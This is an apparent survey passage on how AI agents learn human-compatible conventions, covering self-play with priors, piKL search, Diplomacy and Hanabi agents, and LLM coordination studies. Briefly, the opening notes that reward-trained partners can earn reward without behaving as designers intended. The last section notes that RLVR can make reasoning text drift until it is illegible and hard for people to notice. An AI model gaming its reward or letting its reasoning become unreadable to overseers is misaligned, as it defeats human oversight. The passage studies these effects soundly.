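The change from rewards to programs matters because an agent can earn a reward without behaving as the reward's designer intended. PopGen made partners both ways from the same descriptions. In recorded games judged by a model, the programs matched their descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the reward-trained partners.

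The main tests used scripted partners that the researchers wrote without a language model. The table shows each agent's average score with the partner it did worst with, and the standard deviation, over five runs. The comparison column gives scores for the best of four earlier methods of building a training population.

| Game | Trained with PopGen partners | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
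| Collecting food together | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Hunting rabbits alone or stags together | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

The hunting game shows the clearest improvement. The Overcooked average is almost three times the earlier best, but its standard deviation is larger than the average, so some runs must still have done very badly with their worst partner. In the landmark game, where the four meeting places are equally good and the choice is a pure convention, the results were practically the same.

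The mix of training partners also matters in Overcooked. Most partners in the ordinary self-play population fetched onions, so the agent that trained with them never learned to load onions itself and scored nothing with a partner who didn't load them either. PopGen did not prevent such failures with only one or two described behaviours, but with three or more the worst scores rose sharply.

An adaptive agent trained this way still has to find out how its partner behaves, but the descriptions could shorten the search. For Say-Select, a language model asked to describe sensible ways to play would presumably mention the same-number code long before most of the other 119, which would give Bob a reason to try it first. The PopGen researchers have not tested their agents with people, and they say only a human study can confirm that the variety in their partners helps agents play with humans.

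## Priors from observed play and from ordinary word meanings

A designer who cannot describe a convention in a sentence may still be able to record people using it. A few minutes of recorded traffic would show which side of the road local drivers use, even if nobody writes the rule down. A prior can come from such recordings, or from the ordinary meanings of words, instead of from a language instruction.

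### Self-play with a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, consider an agent that trains in a simulator and then joins a group with its own convention. The agent has a small set of observations, each giving a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it. Training makes a combined loss as small as possible:

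self-play loss − λ Σ log π(a | s)

The first term falls as the agents earn more reward. The second falls as the policy π makes the observed actions more probable, with the sum running over the observations. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, which would suit a quantity to be maximised, although it defines the first term as a loss.)

Training on the second term alone would be behavioural cloning, which needs far more than a few observations to clone a whole policy. But self-play can teach the agent everything except which convention to choose. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group's policies form an equilibrium, meaning that no member could do better by changing only its own policy. This assumption excludes most policies that fit the observations.

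In Say-Select, very little data would be enough to identify the code. If Alice says "1" and Bob picks ball 1, that one turn rules out 96 of the 120 simple codes. After turns with four different numbers, only one code is left, because the remaining number must stand for the remaining ball.

### How data enlarges a basin of attraction

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that observations can help a simpler kind of learner. Two players take turns, each switching to the policy that earns the most with the other's current policy. The program uses the observations only to set the starting policy, which takes the observed action wherever there is one and is random elsewhere.

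The proof compares policies by how close they are to the group's convention. One policy is closer than another if, in every situation, it either does the same as the other or does what the convention prescribes. The theorem requires that the learning process always settles and that the game has a property called Markov strategic complements. This means that when one player moves closer to the convention, the other's best response also moves closer or stays where it was. In driving, for example, the more often oncoming drivers keep right, the more often keeping right is your best choice.

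Under these conditions, every starting point that leads to the convention without data still leads there with data, and at least one observation makes other starting points lead there too.

For the first part, overwriting moves the starting policy closer to the convention, and the second condition keeps it at least as close as the original policy after every later step. Since the original policy eventually reaches the convention, the overwritten one must reach it too. For the second part, correcting a starting policy that leads elsewhere, one situation at a time, eventually produces the convention itself. One of those corrections must therefore move the policy into the convention's basin of attraction, and observing that situation at that point would have the same effect.

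The second condition is hard to satisfy, and it fails even in a signalling game with three states. Suppose the convention uses signals A, B and C for states 1, 2 and 3, but the sender currently uses A in state 2 and B in states 1 and 3. A receiver who gets B has to guess between acts 1 and 3. If the receiver chooses act 1, correcting the sender in state 1, so that it sends A there, means that B comes only from state 3. The best response to B then changes from act 1 to act 3, although the convention prescribes act 2. If the receiver chooses act 3 instead, correcting the sender in state 3 causes the same problem.

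The theorem shows how observations can help, but it gives no guarantee for most signalling codes. It also does not cover neural networks, in which changing the action in one situation affects the actions in many others. That is why Lerer and Peysakhovich keep the observations in the loss throughout training.

A permanent pull towards the data can create new equilibria. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's example, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one agent has to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four gains by switching. Reducing λ to zero during training would avoid this, but Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it at 1 and saw no sign of the problem in their experiments.

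### Traffic, a small language and a hunt

In the first experiment, ten agents drive around a grid. Each earns a point for reaching its goal and loses five for hitting another agent. In 20 self-play runs, two conventions emerged, driving on the left and on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new agents and placed each among nine that already shared a convention. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to guide self-play to the group's convention. Behavioral cloning from the same observations produced poor drivers.

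The second experiment is a signalling game with movement. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols, and a listener has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separate runs did badly when paired. Cloning was enough for the speaker, because its policy only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. The listener also has to learn to move, and clones of it failed badly even with hundreds of observations. Combining self-play with fairly few observations worked for both roles.

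In the third experiment, a version of the Stag Hunt, one convention earns more points than the other. Two agents on a grid earn one point each time they step on a plant, or five points each if they step on a stag at the same moment. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because an agent that goes to the stag earns nothing while its partner is still gathering plants. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, the combined method often learned to hunt, and it scored higher on average than two agents trained together without observations. The observations led training to a convention with a very small basin of attraction.

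All the observations came from trained agents, not people, and every partner in a group followed the same convention. Real groups are less uniform.

### Observations without their situations

Recording what people do can be easier than recording everything they were responding to. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds unpaired data to the method, meaning actions recorded without the observations that led to them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the group's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns a bonus when the discriminator misclassifies its actions as the group's. This pushes the agent to use each action about as often as the group does.

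They count how many policies this leaves. With five states and five signals, a sender has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible policies. If the unpaired data shows that the group uses all five signals equally often, only the 5! = 120 perfect codes remain. Unpaired data can therefore rule out codes with synonyms or shared signals, but it can't favour the same-number code over the shifted one.

The experiments fit this. In one, a network that encodes images of handwritten digits learned from unpaired data to arrange its codes in the same clusters as an existing network, but it assigned the clusters to the wrong digits until it received eight paired examples. In all three tasks, for at least one amount of paired data, the method did as well as others that had twice as much.

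### Search that stays close to human play

With thousands of recorded games, a designer can clone a complete human policy, but the clone is often weaker than the players it copies. It repeats their mistakes and does not plan. A search program plans by simulating each possible move, but its choices can be very different from human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines the two in a method called piKL. Each player maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from the clone, called the anchor policy, τ. This is the same trade-off as in instructRL, except that the prior comes from human play instead of a language model's answers. In a cooperative game, the program estimates the value Q(a) of each action a by simulation, then chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp[Q(a) / λ].

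Suppose the clone assigns one Hanabi move a tenth of the probability of another. At λ = 2, the two moves become equally probable only if the search estimates the less likely move's value to be 4.6 points higher. At λ = 0.5, a difference of 1.2 points is enough.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the KL divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. This limit is loose. If rewards cannot exceed 1 and λ is 0.1, it allows a divergence of up to 10, which is enough for behaviour very different from the anchor's.

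Their Hanabi results show the trade-off more directly. They trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, then measured how often each version's most probable move matched the human's in held-out games. They also had each version play 4,000 games with a copy of itself, either sampling moves according to their probabilities or always taking the most probable one.

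| λ | Human moves predicted | Score, moves drawn at random | Score, most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (search alone) | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 10 | about the same as the clone | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

At λ = 10, the program predicted people as well as the clone did and scored higher, mostly because it avoided blunders, especially those that lose the whole game. Each reduction in λ below 10 moved the program further from human play. Removing the pull completely also lowered the score, probably because each player's search assumed that its partner would act like the clone, and the partner no longer did.

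### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, and they usually need each other's help to make progress. In no-press Diplomacy, the version without negotiation, players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) extended piKL from search to training by self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some staying close to the human clone and others concentrating more on winning. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ, so it can depart from human behaviour even though it predicts such behaviour from others.

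Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. A player's score is a share of the game, so seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards the clone | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
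| BRBot | Trained to do well against the clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA's training method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In games with six people, though, DORA scored slightly less than an equal share.

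Starting from human play was not enough. Another agent began as a clone of human players, then trained by self-play with no constraint to keep it close to how they played. It drifted away from human play during training and averaged 15% against a mixed population of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

Later work on Diplomacy still builds on the method. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play the game, presents piKL as a typical way to keep search close to human strategies.

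### Hanabi with human partners

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, so a high score there is only indirect evidence about conventions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested the approach in Hanabi with people. Their method, piKL3, has three steps:

1. It uses piKL search, with λ between about 1 and 10, to generate games by players of different strengths. A network learns to imitate all of them, which gives a better model of human players than the original clone.
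2. It trains an agent by Q-learning to partner this model. The agent chooses its actions by the rule that instructQ later used, with the original clone as the prior. Here λ is 0.1, enough mainly to decide between moves of similar value.
3. During play, it searches again with λ = 2, to catch serious errors in positions that training never reached.

The second step addresses a weakness of training with a clone. A clone's response to a move that people never make is arbitrary, and an agent can learn to exploit it. Pulling the agent towards human moves reduces its incentive to do this.

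In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with piKL3, one with a simpler agent trained to play with the original clone, and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
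| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts. Both had higher average scores, but piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the experts is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the games are treated as independent. The two agents scored almost the same.

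The last row has the clearest result. Experts averaged over 23 points with other experts they had never met, because they had learned similar conventions from the same community. Neither agent matched that score, and their data came from a website that few of those experts use, which suggests that a prior learned from one group of people may not suit another.

In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents, knowing which was which. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the simpler agent (p = 0.097). They got perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the simpler agent (p = 0.058). This suggests a modest benefit from keeping the agent close to human moves. Every agent in both experiments trained on human data, so the results don't measure how much the data itself contributed.

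### Default meanings and how people use words

Recorded games are unnecessary if the signals are words whose ordinary meanings both players know. But people often depart from those meanings. For example, to distinguish the bluer of two purplish squares, someone may call it "blue" even though they would call it "purple" on its own.

Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, model this as a signalling game with a prior. The speaker has a policy S(u | m), the probability of saying u to convey the meaning m, and the listener has a policy L(m | u). Each also has a default, τ_S or τ_L, which represents how people generally use and understand the words. The two players maximise

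speaker: P(success) − average cost of the words − λ_S KL(S ‖ τ_S)

listener: P(success) − λ_L KL(L ‖ τ_L)

where success means that the listener recovers the intended meaning, and each KL term adds up the divergences over all meanings or all words. The model finds a solution with piKL. When words have no cost and the meanings are equally likely, the speaker's policy after t rounds is

S(u | m) ∝ exp { [ L̄(m | u) + w log τ_S(u | m) ] / [ 1/(ηt) + w ] }

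Here L̄ is the average of the listener's policies so far, η sets the speed of learning, w is λ_S multiplied by the number of meanings, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener's update has the same form with the roles swapped. As t grows, 1/(ηt) approaches zero and the speaker's policy approaches a distribution proportional to τ_S × exp(L̄ / w).

The model reproduces some familiar inferences. Somebody who ate all the cookies also ate some of them, but listeners take "some" to mean "not all", and so does the model's listener. When one word is longer than another and takes more effort to say, the model assigns it to the rarer meaning, as people tend to do.

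Jacob and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements about which object a speaker meant in four small reference games. The main alternative was the rational speech act model, in which a listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener, and so on. In the colour task, each model had to identify which of three colours a person had described.

| Model | Correlation with human judgements | Colours identified correctly |
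|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 73.57% | 83.34% |
| Best response to a literal listener | 90.04% | 74.28% |
| Rational speech acts | 95.07% | 83.41% |
| Regularized Conventions | 95.96% | 83.62% |

The gains over the rational speech act model are small. The correlations come from each model's best settings, and the new model has two weights to tune. In the colour task, even the literal listener did almost as well as the new model, which led the rational speech act model by 0.21 percentage points. The test set is at most a fifth of the dataset's 46,994 descriptions, so that lead amounts to about 20 descriptions or fewer.

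These results support the general idea that people balance success against ordinary meaning, but not the claim that they do so by searching for an equilibrium. The experiments fit a model to human language and did not train agents to play with people.

### Weak and strong priors: a worked example

The same update shows how a convention changes as a prior gets stronger. The following calculation is not in the paper but applies its formula to a small version of Say-Select. Alice must direct Bob to one of two equally likely balls by saying "1" or "2", and neither number carries a penalty. By default, each player connects a number with the matching ball with probability 0.6. Both use the same λ, and w = 2λ because there are two meanings.

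Let x be the probability that Alice says the matching number, and also that Bob picks the matching ball. The two probabilities must be equal once learning has settled. If Alice wants ball 1, saying "1" succeeds with probability x and saying "2" with probability 1 − x, so the matching number has an advantage of 2x − 1. Putting this into the update gives

log[ x / (1 − x) ] = log[ 0.6 / 0.4 ] + (2x − 1) / w

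Any x that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, where neither player's policy changes further. The pair succeeds if both follow the matching code or both invert it, which happens with probability x² + (1 − x)².

| w | x in the ordinary code | Success | x in the inverted code | Success | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | above 0.999 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
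| 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.91 | none | – | – |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.77 | none | – | – |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.57 | none | – | – |

With a weak prior, both codes remain stable solutions of the equation. A third solution, the tipping point, lies between them, and a pair that falls below it moves towards the inverted code. At w = 0.25, players using the inverted code still succeed 93% of the time, so they have little reason to change. But if Alice came from a pair that had learned the inverted code and Bob from a pair that had learned the ordinary one, they would succeed only about 5% of the time.

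When w is above about 0.34, the inverted code disappears and every starting point leads to the ordinary code. But the prior also keeps the players from using that code consistently. They succeed 77% of the time at w = 0.5 and do little better than chance at w = 1.

Lowering the weight w during training avoids having to choose between a strong prior, which selects the code, and a weak one, which lets the players use it fully. At w = 0.5, a pair reaches x = 0.87 from any starting point. If w then falls to 0.1, the pair is far above the tipping point of 0.47, so x climbs to almost 1. Hu and Sadigh similarly reduced λ during their Hanabi training.

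A pair that begins with even probabilities, as the piKL procedure in *Regularized Conventions* does, would reach the ordinary code at any of these weights, because the default always pushes x above 0.5. A strong start matters for learners whose first experiences are random, such as a Q-learner that happens to succeed with the inverted code.

As with instructQ, Alice and Bob could avoid the failures caused by a strong prior by always taking their more probable option. They would then succeed every time at all the weights in the table. The Hanabi clones show the same effect. At λ = 10, the program scored 15.23 when it sampled its moves and 21.98 when it always took the most probable one.

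Removing the pull completely is not always safe. In the two-ball game, a pair that has learned the ordinary code would have to fail for a long time before reaching the other code. No such barrier stopped the Diplomacy agent that started as a clone from drifting away from human play. A large game may have many small changes of convention that don't hurt the agents' results at the time, and a small permanent pull would then be safer than none.

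### What each prior requires

| Source of the prior | What the designer supplies | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Observed play combined with self-play | Situations and actions from the group the agent will join | 20 observations in the traffic game |
| Clone of human players | A large record of games | about 235,000 games in Hanabi |
| Default word meanings | The usual probability of each word for each meaning | a small table, or networks trained on human descriptions |
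| Language instruction | A sentence and a language model to interpret it | 3,852 answers in Hanabi |

The first two amounts differ so much partly because the agents in the traffic game learned to drive through self-play and needed observations only to choose between two conventions. A clone, by contrast, has to learn from the data how to act plausibly in every situation. Hu and colleagues name the need for so much data as the main limitation of their method.

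In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note that driving agents trained purely by self-play can learn effective conventions that are incompatible with people. They trained agents with a simple reward for reaching a destination safely and added 30 minutes of human driving data as a regulariser. Comparable methods that only imitate people use 2,500 times as much human data. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting policies coordinated with recordings of human driving that were not used in training. Recordings cannot react to the agent, so this is a weaker test than traffic with live drivers.

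Default word meanings require no recordings of the game, which makes them attractive for a new task. But they don't include conventions that go beyond what the words already mean. They would link Alice's "1" to ball 1 without providing a signal for quitting, and in Hanabi they would leave out the conventions that recorded games can show.

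## Whether language models bring human conventions with them

Language models learn from human writing, so they might already expect the conventions that people expect. In InstructRL, a person named the convention and GPT-3.5 only had to apply it, so the method did not depend on the model having these expectations. Studies in which language models are the players test whether a model would find the expected convention on its own.

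### Questions with several equally good answers

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 for each city. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players either choose freely, guess what a partner will choose, or try to match a partner's choice. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

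The score is the chance that two players from the same group give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores 1 on average, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The Llama column combines three models and the Qwen column two. The last column shows how the human group's score changed when the researchers mixed in answers from another model, GPT-oss-120B.

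| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen | Change when GPT-oss-120B joins people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | +0.09 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | −0.54 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | −0.19 |
| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | −0.68 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | −0.87 |

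Models from one family usually agreed with each other at least as well as people did. But when Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly agreed with each other better than the models did on the Nottingham questions.

Only the last column bears on human conventions, and its results are mostly negative. In a pool drawn equally from people and the model, half of all random pairs contain one of each. In the bottom row, the score fell from 2.18 for people alone to 1.31 for the mixed pool. Even if the model's answers had agreed with each other no better than chance, a person and the model could have scored only about 1.03 together, almost exactly chance.

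The wording of the task explains some of this. The standard prompt said that the model's partner was another language model, so nothing in it suggested that human behavior was relevant. A different prompt placed the model in Nottingham with a human partner from there, and the loss in the bottom row shrank from 0.87 to 0.49.

On some questions, the models failed to settle on the answer most people chose. People trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. With the Nottingham prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time. In a question about prizes, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. Given the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, most people guessing a partner's choice picked 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number.

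The options in another question were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the rest, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score was then 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, although people had favoured a different place.

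Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option in a randomly ordered list. At its highest reasoning setting, it often answered the Nottingham prompt with 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

The models did better in a bargaining game. Two players each have a square on a board with numbered discs scattered over it, and each privately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player it is assigned to receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Aharon and colleagues matched the models' choices with students' recorded choices. On average, two students earned a combined 51.5 points, a student and GPT-oss-120B earned 60.6, and a student and the smaller GPT-oss-20B earned 47.3. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearest player did best, with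 65.6.

Language models can find a human convention when the task's layout suggests it, as distance does here and matching features did in hint-guess. They are less reliable when the answer depends on what a particular group of people likes.

### Agreement between copies

A model that always chose chocolate would match its own copies every time, but it would match people only when they chose chocolate too. Testing a model with copies of itself is therefore closer to self-play than to a test with people.

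In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 13 models. Two copies of a model played each other only once and could not communicate, but each knew that its partner was the same model. The score is 0 if the pair does as well as the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, 1 if it reaches the best joint outcome, and −1 if it reaches the worst.

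Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Most of the smaller open-weight models made only partial gains, and several scored below −0.5 in games where the players have to choose different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies with the same information tend to reason their way to the same choice, which helps when they need to match but hurts in these games.

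This weakness would matter less in Say-Select, because the rules already give Alice and Bob different roles. Two copies of a model would only need to choose the same code. But the benchmark had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would choose that code too.

The smaller models also did poorly in games between teams of two or three agents. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of them scored below 0 in almost every kind of game. The researchers did not test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost.

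Copies of the same model can also agree on a convention when different models do not. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave "light on" opposite meanings in the cat-and-dog game, but each would presumably have coordinated successfully with a copy of itself.

### How a group of models settles on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied whether models can build a convention through repeated play. Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model but with separate memories. In each interaction, two random agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

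At first several letters were about equally popular, but then one spread until every agent used it. Three of the four models reached this point by about the 15th round, and groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. As in Lipowska and Lipowski's populations, each agent tried only to match its next partner, not to create a convention for the whole group.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. But some groups developed a strong preference for one letter even though their members' first choices were about even.

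Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this in a game with two letters, Q and M. Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is not a statistically significant preference. After one interaction, it nearly always repeated its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it had not. M's share was 48.7% at that point and rose to 56.3% by the third interaction.

The difference came from how agents responded to mixed experience. After failing to match twice, with partners who chose first Q and then M, an agent chose M next 85% of the time. After the mirror-image history, first M and then Q, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. Such histories are common early on, and each extra choice of M makes the next agent more likely to succeed with M.

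Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true of the agents' first choices, but the researchers got the 85% and 45% figures by giving single agents a history and recording their replies. Individual agents therefore do treat the letters differently once they have some experience, which would not show up in a test of their first choices alone.

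#### Is the winning letter arbitrary?

The choice of M is arbitrary in Lewis's sense, because any letter would earn the same points if everyone used it. But these agents respond differently to M and Q, so the two letters are not equally likely to become the convention, unlike the urn learners' two codes. If arbitrariness is a matter of degree, as Simons, Zollman and O'Connor proposed, M is less arbitrary than either of the urn learners' codes.

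A repeatable preference for M does not make M an intuitive convention, because nothing about the game would lead a person to expect it. People did not play this version of the game. The preferred letters also varied between models, so groups running different models could consistently prefer different letters.

Some of these conventions were much easier to overturn than others. The researchers started with a group that agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. To change everyone's choice, these agents had to make up 2% of the group in one case and 67% in another. Groups running Llama-3.1-70B abandoned Q for M, which had the larger basin of attraction in this game, without any added agents.

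Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing a known result rather than forming conventions. The naming game is well known to researchers, so a model could recognise it from its training text. In their reply, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that such leakage could spoil some experiments with groups of models, but argue that it does not rule out studying genuine group dynamics.

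The objection matters a good deal if the question is whether conventions emerge spontaneously, but less if a designer wants a prior, because what the model has learned about how people coordinate is the information the designer needs. Even if the models recognise the game, that would not explain why groups prefer M to Q.

### Hanabi described in words

R3D2, the Hanabi agent that reads the game and its possible moves as text, still trains by self-play, so it can be used to test whether words help such a learner. Sudhakar and colleagues paired three seeds of R3D2 with each other and with agents trained by three other methods. The table gives their average two-player results. When both partners were trained by the same method, they come from different seeds.

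| | Ordinary Q-learning | Other-Play | Off-belief learning | R3D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 15.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Other-Play | 15.4 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Off-belief learning | 3.6 | 4.4 | 24.1 | 10.8 |
| R3D2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 23.7 |

Without any special training objective, R3D2 agents from different seeds played together almost as well as the off-belief agents did. Part of the benefit came from describing the actions in text, since a comparison agent that read the game as text but chose from a fixed list of unnamed actions had consistently lower cross-play scores.

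R3D2 lost more than half its points when paired with agents trained by other methods. Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that it is the more robust partner, and it did score much higher with off-belief agents than Q-learning and Other-Play did. But when each method's three unfamiliar partners are weighted equally, R3D2 averaged 8.1 points and ordinary Q-learning averaged 8.5, mainly because Q-learning and Other-Play agents scored well together.

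The score of 10.8 is the most relevant to people, because off-belief learning did best with the human proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. This score suggests that text moved R3D2 somewhat towards conventions that people can use. The agreement between seeds is weaker evidence, because all the seeds used the same text format and the same small pretrained language model. R3D2 did not play with people in these experiments.

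### Language models as Hanabi players

Language models can also play Hanabi directly. When Sudhakar and colleagues tried GPT-4, it scored at most 3 or 4 points. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 later models in teams of two to five, and the best averaged about 15 to 18. They estimate that experienced human players score about 18 to 23. The models kept their points after losing all three lives, so their scores are higher than they would be under the usual rules. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

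A model may score low because it loses track of the cards rather than because it misunderstands its partner's hints. In the main tests, the program showed models what each player knew. When the models had to keep their own notes, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower on average, and o3 scored about 1.2 points lower.

The researchers also put one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini agents. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, with no sign of the collapse seen when agents trained by self-play change partners. This is preliminary evidence that the two models had no strongly conflicting conventions. They may have had few conventions at all, since players who mostly read hints literally can also work together.

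The prompt changed how some models played. o4-mini discarded only when the team had no hint tokens left if given a short prompt, but more often if the prompt also included strategy advice and a list of possible cards. This change could confuse a partner who had learned to draw inferences from its discards. The longer prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by nearly three points but lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's by about four.

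*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in teams of language models that solve tasks together. Xie, Zhou and colleagues argue that small changes to prompts or sampling can switch a team from one workable way of coordinating to another. They propose rewarding some randomness in each agent's choices, which can leave only one stable solution. This reward alone would not determine which code agents use in Say-Select, because it treats all the codes alike.

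#### One model knows the convention

Language models can also learn a human convention without sharing it with each other. Hanabi players often follow the Good Touch principle, which is to hint only at cards that the team will eventually play. A player who receives a hint can then assume the card is useful.

Hayler and colleagues give an example from a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. The team had already played a yellow 1, so the second yellow 1 in GPT-5.2's hand was useless. GPT-5.2 also held a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", which indicated both cards. An earlier hint had already marked the yellow card as a 1, so Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would identify the red card as newly marked and play it.

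GPT-5.2 reasoned that a hint given after the yellow 1 was on the table must refer to other, playable 1s. This would have been a reasonable assumption with a partner who followed Good Touch. The model then decided to play the card that had been marked longer, which was another yellow 1 and therefore useless.

GPT-5.2 had apparently learned the human convention, Good Touch, from its training text, but Gemini's hint did not follow it. A person who knew Good Touch might well have made the same mistake, while a beginner who had never heard of it might have understood the hint.

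### Drift from ordinary usage

A model can also lose the ordinary meanings it began with if its developers train it further by reinforcement learning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) started with agents that already produced natural language and rewarded them only for succeeding at a task. The agents' messages could easily drift far from ordinary language. This is the same problem as in Say-Select, except that these agents begin with the expected code and training gives them no reason to keep it.

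The researchers treated translation as a communication game and added two constraints. One favoured messages to which a language model assigned high probability, which kept the English grammatical. The other tied the messages to images, which helped preserve what the words referred to. Communication was best with both constraints.

Say-Select would require something beyond the first constraint to connect "1" with ball 1, because "1" and "2" are equally ordinary things for Alice to say.

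More recent training can have a similar effect. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding it when its final answer is correct. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that this reward places no direct pressure on the text the model writes before its answer. By contrast, training a model to copy worked examples penalises it for departing from their wording. With the reward for correct answers, both the style of the reasoning and what its terms refer to can drift, sometimes making the reasoning illegible to people.

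This shows that a model can keep giving correct answers while its use of words becomes harder for people to follow. Such models might not misuse "1" in Say-Select, though, because reasoning text is not the same as a signal to a partner. If a partner understood the new usage, the drift would be harder to notice because the team's score would not fall.

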